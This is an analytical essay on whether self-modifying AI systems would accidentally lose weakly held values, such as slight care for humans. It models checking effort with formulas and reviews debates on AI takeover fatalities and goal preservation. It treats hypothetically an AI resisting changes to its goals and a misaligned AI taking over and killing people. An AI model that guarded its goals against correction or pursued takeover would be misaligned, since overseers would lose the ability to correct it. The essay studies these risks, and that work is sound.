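# Accidental loss of weakly held values in AI systems that modify themselves

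## Self-modification, weak values and the question

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, its learned parameters, or the design of its successor. Most of the theory about such systems concerns what would happen to their goals, and it usually treats the goal as a single thing that a system either keeps or loses. But a system might have many goals, give some far less weight than others, and still aim to keep all of them. Much less research has examined whether such a system would tend to lose its minor goals first, by accident, because guarding them carefully isn't worth the effort.

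A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose an agent has three: it wants to prove new theorems, to keep its promises, and to see the birds in a certain wetland survive. Each has a *weight* (w), the share of all the value the agent could attain that depends on that terminal value. The weights sum to 1, for example 0.9 for the theorems, 0.099 for the promises and 0.001 for the birds. The birds' survival is then a *weak value*, a terminal value with a small weight. The agent still wants it for its own sake, but would give it up first if it had to choose.

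A *rewrite* is a single self-modification or the creation of a single successor. An agent rewrites itself when it edits its source code, retrains the neural network that drives its behavior, or designs a separate system to take over its work. Creating a successor counts because an agent that cannot edit itself can get the same result by other means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, mentioned building a proxy system with the new design, hiring outside agents, and running improved code through an interpreter. Learning a fact is not a rewrite, because an agent that finds out the wetland has dried up will act differently but still want the same things.

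### Why an agent would protect its goals

The standard argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. An agent rates each action by how well its consequences serve the agent's current goals. Rewriting itself is an action with unusually long-lasting consequences, since everything the later version does follows from it. If the later version has other goals, it will spend its whole future on things that the current goals rate poorly. The agent therefore avoids rewrites that would change its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a machine that produces paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. When it decides, it still judges each option by how many paperclips would result, so it is likely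 to reject the switch.

Omohundro considered accidental changes as well as tampering. At Stanford he said that a self-improving system would put a very high priority on keeping its utility function (the rule that scores possible futures by how much the agent prefers them) from "being accidentally mutated". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, he expected systems to deliberate carefully before any self-modification, because a change that subtly altered their goals could spoil their entire future by their present standards. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he called the utility function the most precious part of a system and predicted that systems would store their data redundantly and with error detection.

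His examples are mostly large changes, such as a book-lover becoming a book-burner, or a chess robot taking up checkers and so playing less chess. In the 2008 presentation he claimed that any change in the utility function leads to a complete change in future behavior, which is too strong for an agent with many goals. If the agent above stops valuing the birds, its successor still pursues theorems and promises, and can still attain 0.999 of what the old version wanted. The agent has a reason to prevent that loss, but that reason is one nine-hundredth as strong as its reason to protect the value it places on theorems.

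An agent that always picks the better option will keep even its weakly held values if it can check its successors perfectly and without using any resources. If two successors differ only in whether they still value birds, the check will identify the one that does. By the agent's present values that successor is better, perhaps by only a billionth of the total, and the agent will pick it however small the margin. Theorists have since proved versions of goal preservation for idealized agents of roughly this kind.

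### The argument for selective loss

Real checks cost something and sometimes miss things. Once that is so, there is an argument that weak values are in more danger than strong ones:

1. Checking costs something. To verify that a value survived a rewrite, the agent must spend time or computation that it could have put to other use.
2. The benefit of a check grows with the weight of the value. Catching the loss of the theorems saves 0.9 of all attainable value, and catching the loss of the birds saves 0.001.
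3. So a rational agent spends less on checking its weak values than on checking its strong ones.
4. So errors get past it more often in the weak values, and it loses them more often.

No published work appears to make this whole argument, which the list assembles from parts. The models used to test it in later sections are also new, so they have not had the scrutiny a published result gets.

Omohundro came close to addressing this question in his Stanford talk, which gave high priority to protecting the utility function. The talk also presents his "resource balance principle", by which a rational system divides its effort so that a little more would do equal good anywhere. He applied the principle to memory, learning time, theorem proving and even the sizes of hearts and lungs, but not to protecting one goal versus another.

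Some steps are more secure than others. Step 1 is hard to dispute, though the effort involved could turn out to be trivial. Step 3 assumes that the agent can check one value without checking the others in the same pass, which is false if, for example, the agent compares two copies of a whole file. Step 4 assumes that an unchecked error is about as likely to affect a weak value as a strong one. It also assumes that extra checking of the strong values lowers their risk, but some errors may be impossible to find with any feasible amount of checking.

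### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

The argument covers only accidental loss. A loss is deliberate when the agent foresees it and goes ahead anyway. In a mild example from Miller and colleagues, an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. After settling the conjecture, it deletes the part of its utility function that can no longer apply, to save memory. In a more extreme case, they think an AI in a fiercely competitive environment would abandon almost all of its original goals for ones that made other agents treat it better.

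Omohundro recounted an accidental software fault at Stanford. In June 1996 the flight software of an Ariane 5 rocket tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one that could not hold it, and the rocket blew up 40 seconds after takeoff. Nobody had decided that the rocket could do without that number. An agent that moves its values into a new format could lose its concern for the birds in much the same way. The entry for the birds might fail to convert, and the new version could still do well on every test of theorem-proving and promise-keeping, with no test about birds to reveal the loss.

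The distinction between accidental and deliberate loss is less clear than it looks, because the agent may have skipped the bird test on purpose, knowingly accepting a risk. But it did not want to lose the value, and it would have run the test if doing so had required no resources. An agent that deletes a value to save memory or win allies would delete it even if it had perfect tests.

### What hangs on a weak value

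A value that an agent holds only weakly may still matter enormously to somebody else. Writers on AI risk have debated this at some length for one case, a very powerful AI system that cares only slightly about humans.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them in the course of using the resources of the Earth and the Sun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the key question is whether the AI would care about humans even a tiny amount. He guessed that killing humans would gain it only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, since keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend far more than that on all kinds of causes, including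 protecting people and animals they mostly don't care about.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) calculates a similar fraction from geometry but draws the opposite conclusion. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun in collectors would give up that share of the light by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the share is not enough reason to expect the AI to give it up, just as Bernard Arnault will not send you $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion.

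The two positions are closer than they sound, and a line of arithmetic shows where they meet. Let w be the AI's weight on human survival and f the fraction of its resources that human survival costs, and suppose that everything else it wants grows in proportion to its resources. Sparing humans gains it w and costs it f·(1 − w), so it spares them when

w > f·(1 − w),

which for small numbers is nearly the same as w > f. If w is zero, the AI refuses at any price, and this is the situation with Arnault. If w is a millionth and f is a billionth, the AI agrees with a factor of about a thousand to spare, and this is Christiano's hope. Now let an accident during a rewrite take w from a millionth to zero. The AI loses a millionth of what it wanted. The humans may lose their lives, but only the millionth enters into the AI's decision about how carefully to check.

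(It cuts both ways. Christiano wrote that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would decide the matter, so if the weak value were a slight wish to harm people, its accidental loss would be good news.)

Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would keep them alive depends on what would otherwise kill them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Christiano about deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks an extremely small motivation could prevent these, because keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of long-run resources. He guesses that such a motivation is perhaps 85 percent likely to exist, and around 70 percent likely both to exist and to be enough. He does not expect it to help much if killing people makes the takeover easier or if the AI wants people dead, since the motivation would then have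 to be large, perhaps one of the AI's top priorities. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so these percentages are rough.

Greenblatt also considers how a small motivation could fail even against industrial expansion. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wants, which means a larger f. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to coordinate. Or the AI might care slightly about humans but never get around to acting on it, just as human organizations rarely handle tiny priorities well when these take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He finds this last possibility plausible but unlikely. It resembles step 3 above in that small things get too little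 attention, but the AI in his example still has the value and only neglects to act on it.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight caring would be of the right kind. They suppose, for the sake of argument, an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and object that its other preferences would distort this one. Humans who want to preserve nature would probably still remove some of its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. The quoted phrase can also be interpreted in many ways, even without distortion. The AI might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or hold humanity to the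 values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. These objections concern what the weak value is and how stronger values affect it, so they could hold even for an AI that copied its values perfectly at every rewrite.

A brief footnote on the same page adds that they would mostly not expect such a preference to last once the AI started reflecting and self-modifying. Another page of the companion, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, argues that an AI is liable to remove whatever seeds of curiosity or kindness its developers manage to plant. For example, an AI that has a curious impulse but no fondness for it may notice that it can calculate the value of new information directly, and deliberately remove the impulse. The page comes close to describing accidental loss only when it says that small twists in the early thoughts of a self-modifying AI could cause some odd preference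 to win out over all the others. But such a twist might favor any preference, and the page gives no reason why weak ones should suffer more copying errors.

The curiosity case also does not carry over easily to a value that is weak but terminal. The AI can drop curiosity without loss because the impulse was a means, and it has found a better one. But if it wants humans to flourish for their own sake, even slightly, then by Omohundro's argument deleting that want counts as a loss. In an early and messy system, it may be unclear which impulses are means and which are ends, and the AI could resolve this on reflection in a way that is bad for humans. Soares may well be right, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that making an AI care a tiny bit "under reflection" is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He points to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence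 can go with almost any goal, and to the fragility of value, neither of which concerns copying errors. If an AI does end up with such a value and gains nothing by trading it away, error looks like the main remaining way to lose it, and none of these writers works out how likely that is.

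## How an agent would divide its checking among its values

An agent's chance of losing a weak value by error depends largely on how much checking that value gets, and a small model can quantify this relationship. Naval search planners, economists and engineers all use versions of the model's long-established mathematics, but applying it to an agent's own values is new.

Consider a single rewrite by an agent that can check each of its values separately, perhaps because each has its own test. The *stake* (S) is the total value that the agent expects from the future, in units of checking effort. If S is a billion, saving the whole future is worth a billion units of effort. The *unchecked risk* (q) is the chance that the rewrite destroys a value nobody checks. The agent can lower that chance by spending *checking effort* (c) on the value, and the *checking power* (k) sets how fast the chance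 falls. The *remaining risk* (p), after checking, is

p = q·exp(−k·c).

If k is 1, each unit of effort cuts the risk to about 37 percent of what it was. This happens when every unit has the same chance of catching an error that the earlier units missed. Planners of searches for wrecks at sea often make the same assumption. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists the exponential among the most common formulas for how the chance of detection grows with effort.

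### The cheapest division of effort

Losing a value of weight w costs the agent w·S. For each value, the expected loss plus the price of checking is therefore

w·S·q·exp(−k·c) + c,

and the agent picks the efforts that make the sum of these costs over all its values as small as possible. Since each check affects only one value, it can settle them one at a time. A little more effort reduces the expected loss at the rate k·w·S·p and costs 1 per unit, so the agent goes on until the two are equal. For every value that it checks, this gives

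p = 1/(k·S·w), with c = ln(k·q·S·w)/k.

The formula for effort reaches zero when w = 1/(k·q·S). Below that weight, even the first bit of checking takes more effort than the reduction in risk is worth, so the agent does none and the risk stays at q.

Effort grows only with the logarithm of weight, but remaining risk is inversely proportional to weight. So a modest difference in care can go with an enormous difference in safety. Take S = 10⁹, k = 1 and q = 0.01, which puts the no-checking threshold at a weight of 10⁻⁷:

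| Weight | Checking effort | Remaining risk | Expected loss, in units of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 16.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻² | 0.01 |

The value with a weight near 1 gets seven times as much checking as the one with a weight of a millionth, and is a million times less likely to be lost. The value placed on wetland birds, with a weight of 0.001, gets more than half as much checking as the strongest value, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of making the agent stop caring about the birds. That risk is small for a single rewrite, but an agent may rewrite itself many times.

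The pattern arises because the agent checks each value until its expected loss falls to the same amount, 1/k, as the last column shows. A heavy value has to be much safer than a light one to reach that level. The same thing happens in a search for a sunken ship. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) builds on a theory that Koopman began to publish in 1946 for dividing a limited search effort over an area. Each location's probability of holding the ship corresponds to a value's weight. With exponential detection, the best plan gives each location an effort that depends on the logarithm of its probability, and gives none to locations below a cut-off. If the search fails, the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the area already searched, because the more promising locations were searched just enough more to bring their probability down to that of the rest.

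The order of the risks does not depend on the exponential formula. It holds whenever more effort means less risk. Suppose that two values are equally fragile and equally easy to check, but the heavier one is at greater risk. The agent could swap the amounts of effort it devotes to them, without changing the total, and expect to lose less. So a rational agent never leaves the heavier of two such values at greater risk.

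The size of the gap is less certain, because a remaining risk of 10⁻⁹ requires checks that miss almost nothing, and some errors may be impossible to find. If undetectable errors destroy any given value once in 10,000 rewrites, checking cannot bring its risk below 10⁻⁴. In the example above, a value with a weight near 1 would then have a remaining risk of just over 10⁻⁴, and one with a weight of a millionth would have 1.1 × 10⁻³. The weak value would still be at greater risk, but by a factor of 11 instead of a million. As undetectable errors make up more of the total risk, the agent's priorities have less effect on which values it loses.

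### Whether weak values really get no checking

A rational agent may do nothing at all for a value it wants to keep, and the same cut-off appears in the theory of signal compression, which suggests that it is not just an artifact of the model. Suppose an engineer has a limited number of bits with which to describe a signal made of several components. If the components vary independently and follow bell curves, the best scheme is called *reverse water-filling*. Draw each component as a column whose height is its variance (a measure of how much it varies), and draw one horizontal line, the water level, across all the columns. Components whose columns stay below the line get no bits, and each of the others gets bits in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of its column's height to the line's height. *PrismQuant* (2026) extends this logarithmic rule to signals from a mixture of sources.

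*Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) explains that components with higher variance get more bits because they affect the total error more, and that when bits are scarce, the best code sends no information about some of the lowest-variance components. Under extreme compression, only the components with the largest variance get any bits, according to *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024).

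Apart from constants, the algebra is the same, with weight in place of variance and the no-checking threshold in place of the water level. The error left in every component above the water level equals that level, just as the expected loss from every checked value equals 1/k. Weak values do better than low-variance components, because an unchecked value in the example still survives 99 rewrites out of 100, while a component that gets no bits is always missing from the compressed signal.

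The cut-off also appears in economic models of attention. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) describes a decision-maker who could in principle consider thousands of facts, such as his income, interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazon forest. He gives each fact an amount of attention between 0 and 1. At 0 he uses a default such as the long-run average, at 1 he uses the true figure, and in between he adjusts part of the way from the default to the true figure. A fact is more important if it varies more, if it should change his action more, or if a wrong action would do him more harm. When each unit of attention takes the same effort, he ignores every fact whose importance falls below a threshold. For the others, the share of the full adjustment that he leaves out is inversely proportional to the fact's importance, just as remaining risk is inversely proportional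 to weight.

Gabaix also shows that whether there is a threshold depends on how the cost rises with attention. If the cost rises with the square of attention, the first small amount has almost no cost, and the decision-maker gives at least a little attention to everything. If any attention at all carries a fixed cost, the threshold returns, and attention jumps as soon as a fact crosses it. Similarly, an agent would check all of its values at least briefly if a brief check had almost no cost, but this would do little to protect the weakest ones. With a cost of c² in place of c, the value with a weight of 10⁻⁹ in the table would get an effort of about 0.005, which lowers its risk from 1 percent to 0.995 percent.

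Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly this way. Gabaix cites one study in which consumers gave taxes about 35 percent of the weight they deserved, and another in which car buyers gave fuel prices 72 percent. But he notes that no experiment has established the exact shape of the attention function. These studies also concern facts that people overlook when they choose. An agent deciding how well to protect its own values faces a different problem, even if the arithmetic is similar.

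### Larger stakes and the cost of delay

The value of S used so far, 10⁹, was arbitrary, and the threshold depends heavily on it. The threshold can be high for an agent with little computing ahead of it. If its whole future consists of a million hours of computing and one unit of checking takes an hour, S is only 10⁶, and the agent doesn't check any value with a weight below 10⁻⁴.

The stake, S, would be much larger for an AI that expected to spread through space. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the stars in the part of the universe we could still affect give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts. Suppose that one unit of checking used all the power humanity controls for a year, and that the AI expected to have all that starlight for only one year. S would still be about 3 × 10³³. With k and q as before, the threshold falls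 to a weight of about 3 × 10⁻³², and a value with a weight of a trillionth has a remaining risk of about 3 × 10⁻²². The AI would use 45 units of checking on that value and 73 on one with a weight near 1, both tiny amounts compared with S.

This is a serious problem for the argument for selective loss. In most scenarios where an AI's slight concern for humans decides whether they live, the AI wins an enormous future and would therefore have the resources to protect even its weakest values. Those values are still more likely to be lost than the strong ones, but the risk is so small that the difference hardly matters.

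One reply is that checking takes time as well as resources, and that the price of time grows with the stake. Suppose each unit of checking delays the agent's plans, and each such delay forfeits a fraction d of the whole future. The cost of checking a value is then d·S·c, and the agent minimizes the sum of

w·S·q·exp(−k·c) + d·S·c.

S now multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the choice. For each value that it checks, the agent ends up with

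p = d/(k·w),

and it does not check values with a weight below d/(k·q). However much there is to win, a delay costs proportionally more.

If d = 10⁻¹², with k = 1 and q = 0.01 as before, the threshold is now 10⁻¹⁰. A value with a weight of 10⁻⁹ is checked until its remaining risk is 0.1 percent. One with a weight of 10⁻¹² is below the threshold, so it goes unchecked and its risk stays at 1 percent.

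The choice of d is an assumption. Ord calculates that the expansion of space shrinks the volume we could ever affect by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a loss of 10⁻¹² corresponds to a delay of about two days. But there is no evidence that a unit of checking would take an advanced AI two days. If it took one second, d would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the threshold would drop to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

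Ord concludes that there is no real reason to rush. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilization's chance of success, or the quality of what it achieved, by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI would be willing to wait up to about 26 minutes to remove a 1 percent risk to a value with a weight of a trillionth, 18 days for a billionth, and 50 years for a millionth. If delay is harmful only because space is expanding, an AI with Christiano's millionth of concern for humans has plenty of time to check that this concern survived.

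Rivals could raise d much further. Ord's calculation is for a single civilization with no rivals. Suppose that several AIs are competing, that a unit of checking takes a week, and that each week's delay gives the others an extra one-in-a-million chance of taking everything. Then d is 10⁻⁶ and the threshold is 10⁻⁴, a million times higher than before. The birds, with a weight of 0.001, have a remaining risk of one in a thousand, and a concern for humans with a weight of a millionth gets no checking. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured how much risk delay would add in such a race. Impatience also raises d. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year loses about a millionth of what it wants with every hour of waiting. So the racing and impatience that Greenblatt considered would also make an AI more likely to lose a slight concern for humans by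 accident.

However, the reply assumes that the agent runs its checks one after another. If the agent can run them in parallel, the delay is only as long as the longest check. The strongest value justifies a long check, and the agent can check every other value for the same length of time without adding delay. It then chooses a single duration for all its checks, and the remaining risk is d/k for every value, regardless of weight. In the race above, that risk is one in a million for theorems, birds and humans alike. The agent still has to pay for the extra hardware, but that is an ordinary expense, which is negligible next to a large stake.

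Running checks side by side helps less if they compete for something scarce, such as the attention of the one verifier that the agent trusts. Economists have studied this kind of limit as *rational inattention*. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) considers agents whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes such agents as unable to process all the available information but able to choose which pieces to attend to.

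Suppose that the agent who values theorems, promises and birds can use only ten units of checking on a rewrite, with k = 1 and q = 0.01. Its best allocation is 6.1 units to the theorems and 3.9 to the promises. The birds get none until the budget passes 11.4 units. S is again irrelevant, because the budget is fixed however large the stake. An agent with a great deal at stake would probably build a second verifier, so a hard limit is more plausible when somebody else imposes it, for instance a developer who allots a fixed amount of computing to each update.

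The risk of selective loss therefore depends on more than the size of an agent's future. It remains a danger for an agent with limited prospects. It is also a danger for one with vast prospects if its checks must run one at a time and it is either short of time or limited to a fixed amount of checking. An AI with no rivals, plenty of hardware and no deadline except the expansion of space would have little excuse for losing any value it could check.

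### When a weak value is safer than a strong one

So far every value has had the same k and q. Real values might differ greatly in both, and then weight would no longer determine the order.

Suppose the concern for birds is stored in one labeled entry that the agent can easily compare before and after a rewrite, so its k is 1. The commitment to promises is spread through thousands of judgments about what counts as a promise and when circumstances excuse breaking one, so its k is 0.001. With S = 10⁹ and q = 0.01, the agent devotes about 9 units of checking to the concern for birds and about 6,900 to the commitment to promises, which leaves risks of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ respectively. Although the commitment to promises has 99 times the weight and gets about 750 times the checking, the agent is still ten times as likely to lose it.

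The formula p = 1/(k·S·w) shows why. Among the values the agent checks, the remaining risk falls as k multiplied by w rises, so a value that is a thousand times lighter but more than a thousand times easier to check ends up with less risk than the heavier one. Hong makes a similar point about searches at sea. If a ship is easier to detect in some places than in others, a failed search no longer leaves it equally likely to be anywhere in the area searched.

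The unchecked risk q determines how much effort the agent puts into checking a value, and whether it checks at all. It is absent from the formula for p because the agent works on a fragile value until it is as safe as a sturdy one of the same weight. The agent may leave a value unchecked because it is already safe enough, so an unchecked value is in danger only if it is also fragile. For example, suppose S = 10⁹ and k = 1, and a rewrite would destroy a value with a weight of a millionth only once in 10 billion times. That value gets no checking, yet its remaining risk of 10⁻¹⁰ is a tenth of the risk to a fragile value with a weight near 1 after 16 units of work.

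In practice, these differences could help or hurt weak values. A weak value could be simple, like a wish to keep one wetland from drying out, and simple values tend to be easy to test. It could also be weak because training barely instilled it, in which case it might be fragile and hard to locate. The model does not establish which case is more common.

### Testing only the total score

One common way of checking makes weak values harder to check because they are weak. An agent might let the new version act, score the results by all its values together, and compare the total with the old version's, instead of testing each value separately. A drop would show that something had gone wrong. This method is natural if the agent has a single measure of success, and it covers every value in the same set of trials.

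But scores vary from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to any fault, and a small loss is hard to see among the variation. Put the total attainable value at 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the total score, a measure of how far a typical trial lies from the average. The average of n trials then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A successor that has lost a value of weight w scores lower by w on average. If the agent wants that drop to be z times as large as the random variation in its average, it needs about

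n = (z·σ/w)²

trials. This assumes that it already knows the old version's average precisely, and it needs more if it does not. With z = 3 and σ = 1, detecting the loss of a value with a weight of 0.1 takes 900 trials. For a weight of 0.001 it takes 9 million, and for a millionth it takes 9 trillion. Each time the weight falls by a factor of 10, the number of trials rises by a factor of 100.

Checking power, k in the earlier model, is now proportional to the square of a value's weight instead of being the same for every value. As a rough approximation with σ = 1, if the agent flags a loss when the average falls more than halfway to the level expected after one, its chance of missing the loss is about exp(−n·w²/8). So k is about w²/8, with one trial as the unit of effort. With S = 10⁹ and q = 0.01 again, the weight below which the agent does no checking rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 0.009. The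 birds are now below this threshold. For an agent that looks only at the total, protecting them would take more effort than it is worth, so their risk of loss stays at 1 percent, compared with one in a million under a separate check.

The agent can reduce the number of trials it needs in two ways. It can put the old and new versions through the same trials under the same conditions, which cancels much of the random variation. Cutting σ by a factor of 100 reduces 9 million trials to 900. It can also test the value directly, for instance by putting the successor in charge of a simulated wetland and counting the birds. Losing the value changes most of the score in such a test, so the number of trials needed is the same whether birds have a tenth of the weight in the agent's values or a billionth. If the random variation is as large as the difference between a successor that cares about birds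 and one that doesn't, nine trials are enough for z = 3.

To test whether a successor has kept a value, though, the agent has to know that it has the value and what a successor without it would do differently. That is easy for an agent whose values are in a written list. If training has spread the agent's values through a neural network, some of the weakest may never have affected its behavior enough for it to notice them, so it would not test for them.

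## What happens over many rewrites

A one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a value at each rewrite is minor for an agent that rewrites itself twice, but serious for one that does so every hour. Repetition matters because the loss of a terminal value tends to be permanent. An agent that has stopped caring about wetland birds has no wish to start again, because it judges the change by its current values, just as its predecessor did when it wanted to go on caring. The value therefore has to survive every rewrite, unless somebody restores it from a backup.

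Let p₁ be the remaining risk at the first rewrite, p₂ the risk at the second if the value has lasted that long, and so on. The chance that the value survives n rewrites is

(1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − pₙ).

If the risk is always the same p, this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to exp(−n·p). With the remaining risks calculated earlier for S = 10⁹, k = 1 and q = 0.01, the results are:

| Weight | Risk per rewrite | Chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites | Rewrites until loss is as likely as not |
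|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 10⁻⁹ | nearly 100% | 693 million |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 693,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 37% | 693 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.004% | 69 |

A value that the agent checks lasts k·S·w rewrites on average, so its life expectancy is proportional to its weight.

The 37 percent chance of survival would be much lower for an agent that plans ahead. A value with a weight of a millionth is worth 1,000 units of effort to this agent, but checking it takes 2.3 units per rewrite, or 2,300 units over 1,000 rewrites. Suppose that all the benefit comes after the last rewrite. Working backward, the agent would check this value only during about the last 380 rewrites. It would accept a 1 percent risk of losing the value at each earlier rewrite, which lowers the chance of survival to about 0.06 percent. An agent would still guard a value with a weight near 1 through all 1,000 rewrites, because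 doing so takes about 16,000 units of effort and the value is worth about a billion.

The agent would still rewrite itself despite the danger to its weak values. If a rewrite carries a 1 percent risk of losing a value with a weight of one millionth, the agent would accept that risk for any improvement in its prospects greater than one part in 100 million.

If the rewrites never end, a value has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks of losing it at each rewrite have a finite sum, so keeping each risk small is not enough. Suppose the risk is 1 percent at the first rewrite, half of that at the second, a third at the third, and so on. The sum grows without limit, so the agent is certain to lose the value eventually, though it still has an 81 percent chance of having kept it after a billion rewrites. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and falls to a quarter of that at the second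 rewrite, a ninth at the third, a sixteenth at the fourth, and so on, the sum never exceeds 0.017, and the value has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about an AI's whole goal system in an online debate about safety methods. He claimed that if each rewrite has an independent chance of damaging the goals, damage becomes practically certain over a billion rewrites. He did not think perfect safety was possible, but he wanted designers to look for methods with no independent chance of failure at each rewrite. He thought this might be feasible because an AI's early self-modification takes place inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably.

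He applied the claim to any independent chance, which is too strong. A risk of 10⁻¹² per rewrite adds up to only 0.1 percent over a billion rewrites. A risk of 10⁻⁹ adds up to 63 percent and a risk of 10⁻⁸ to more than 99.99 percent, so the claim is right for risks well above one in a billion. A billion rewrites would take about 32 years at one per second, but an unchecked value in the table has a 99 percent chance of being gone after only 458 rewrites.

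### Failures that share a cause

One commenter in the same debate objected that the failures could not be independent, because they would all depend on whether the AI's way of modifying itself has a flaw that damages its goals with some frequency. If it has no such flaw, the commenter argued, the risk does not grow with the number of rewrites, even over a billion of them.

Two agents can each have a 1 percent chance of losing a value at their first rewrite but face very different risks over many rewrites. One faces a new 1 percent chance at every rewrite, so after 1,000 rewrites it has almost certainly lost the value. The other has a 1 percent chance of having a faulty copying program that destroys the value on first use, and otherwise has a sound one. After 1,000 rewrites, it still has a 99 percent chance of having kept the value.

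The commenter added that a good record is evidence against a flaw, at least one that often causes losses. If there is a 10 percent chance that the copying program has a flaw that causes a loss in half of all rewrites, ten rewrites without a loss reduce that chance to about 0.01 percent. If the flaw would cause a loss only once in 1,000 rewrites, the same record reduces the chance only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

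A record of apparently clean rewrites is useful evidence that a value has survived only if the agent would have noticed its loss. An agent that thoroughly checks its concern for theorems and acts on it all day will soon notice if a rewrite has damaged it. If the agent never checks its concern for birds, ten apparently clean rewrites are little evidence that the concern is still there. A version that has lost this concern also won't be motivated by it to look for the fault.

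A single error can also damage several values. A program that corrupts the whole file of values endangers the values about theorems and birds equally, and the checks on the theorems will expose the error. Selective loss requires errors that can damage one value without damaging the others.

Formal proof is one way to make the risk shared across rewrites rather than separate for each. *Tiling agents* examines how an agent that builds successors much like itself, which build successors in turn, can trust that their goals will stay similar to its own. In a deterministic logical system where all the agents use the same axioms, the original agent can base this trust on a proof that whatever its successors conclude will be true. If the axioms are sound, rewrites add no separate risk. The remaining risk is that the axioms are unsound, which would make every rewrite suspect from the start, so the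 number of rewrites matters much less.

### A limit on total risk

Another commenter, in a related discussion, thought that logic was not the only way to stop risks from accumulating, and proposed a *supermartingale*. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The simplest examples in the lecture notes *Martingales* are running totals of independent random steps. If the steps average zero, the total is a martingale, and if they average less than zero, it is a supermartingale and tends to fall.

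We can apply this to rewrites by giving the agent a danger level between 0 and 1, where the value is lost for good if the level reaches 1. If the level is a supermartingale, its chance of ever reaching 1 is no greater than its starting level. For example, suppose the level starts at 0.01 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.01 at each rewrite, until it reaches either 0 or 1 and stays there. The total chance of loss is then 1 percent, however many rewrites that takes. Each rewrite before then can raise the danger, but the level usually reaches 0 soon.

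A reply in the discussion gave a similar example of a civilization that dies if its share of the universe's resources reaches zero. If that share never falls on average, the civilization's chance of surviving forever is at least as large as its present share. But the person who gave the example suspected that it only restated the problem. Nobody wants an independent chance of failure at every step, and the supermartingale condition does not provide a way to avoid one.

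That suspicion seems mathematically right to me, because an agent with well-calibrated beliefs always has such a quantity, namely its current estimate of the chance that it will someday lose the value.

If an agent has a steady 1 percent risk per rewrite and will keep rewriting itself forever, that estimate starts at 1 and the guarantee is useless. The hard part is getting the starting estimate low. Another objection in the discussion was that testing could not provide the necessary guarantees, because a successor that passes its tests in one setting may fail in another.

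The proposer answered that a new description of a problem can suggest new solutions. An agent could take a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. This rule is sensible but could still fail to protect weak values. If the danger level measures the share of all attainable value that the agent expects to lose, the certain loss of its concern for birds raises the level by only 0.1 percentage points. The agent could lose that concern and several equally weak values while staying well within a limit of 1 percent. It would need a separate limit for each value to protect them all.

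### Getting better at checking

Another objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion was that it ignored learning. A problem that an AI's first designers can't solve might be solved in its fourth or tenth generation, so there is no reason to assume that a bug will persist through a billion rewrites.

Others replied that a bug in how an AI decides on its own modifications could stop it from recognizing bugs, or make it add more. One of them argued that errors might correct themselves if something pushes every version toward the same general trait, such as pursuing goals competently, but that nothing comparable pushes an AI that has lost a particular terminal value back toward it. The AI can learn what its predecessors wanted, but this is only another fact about the world, like the mass of the Moon. If it later becomes more skilled, it can protect the values it still has, but it has no reason to restore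 the ones it lost.

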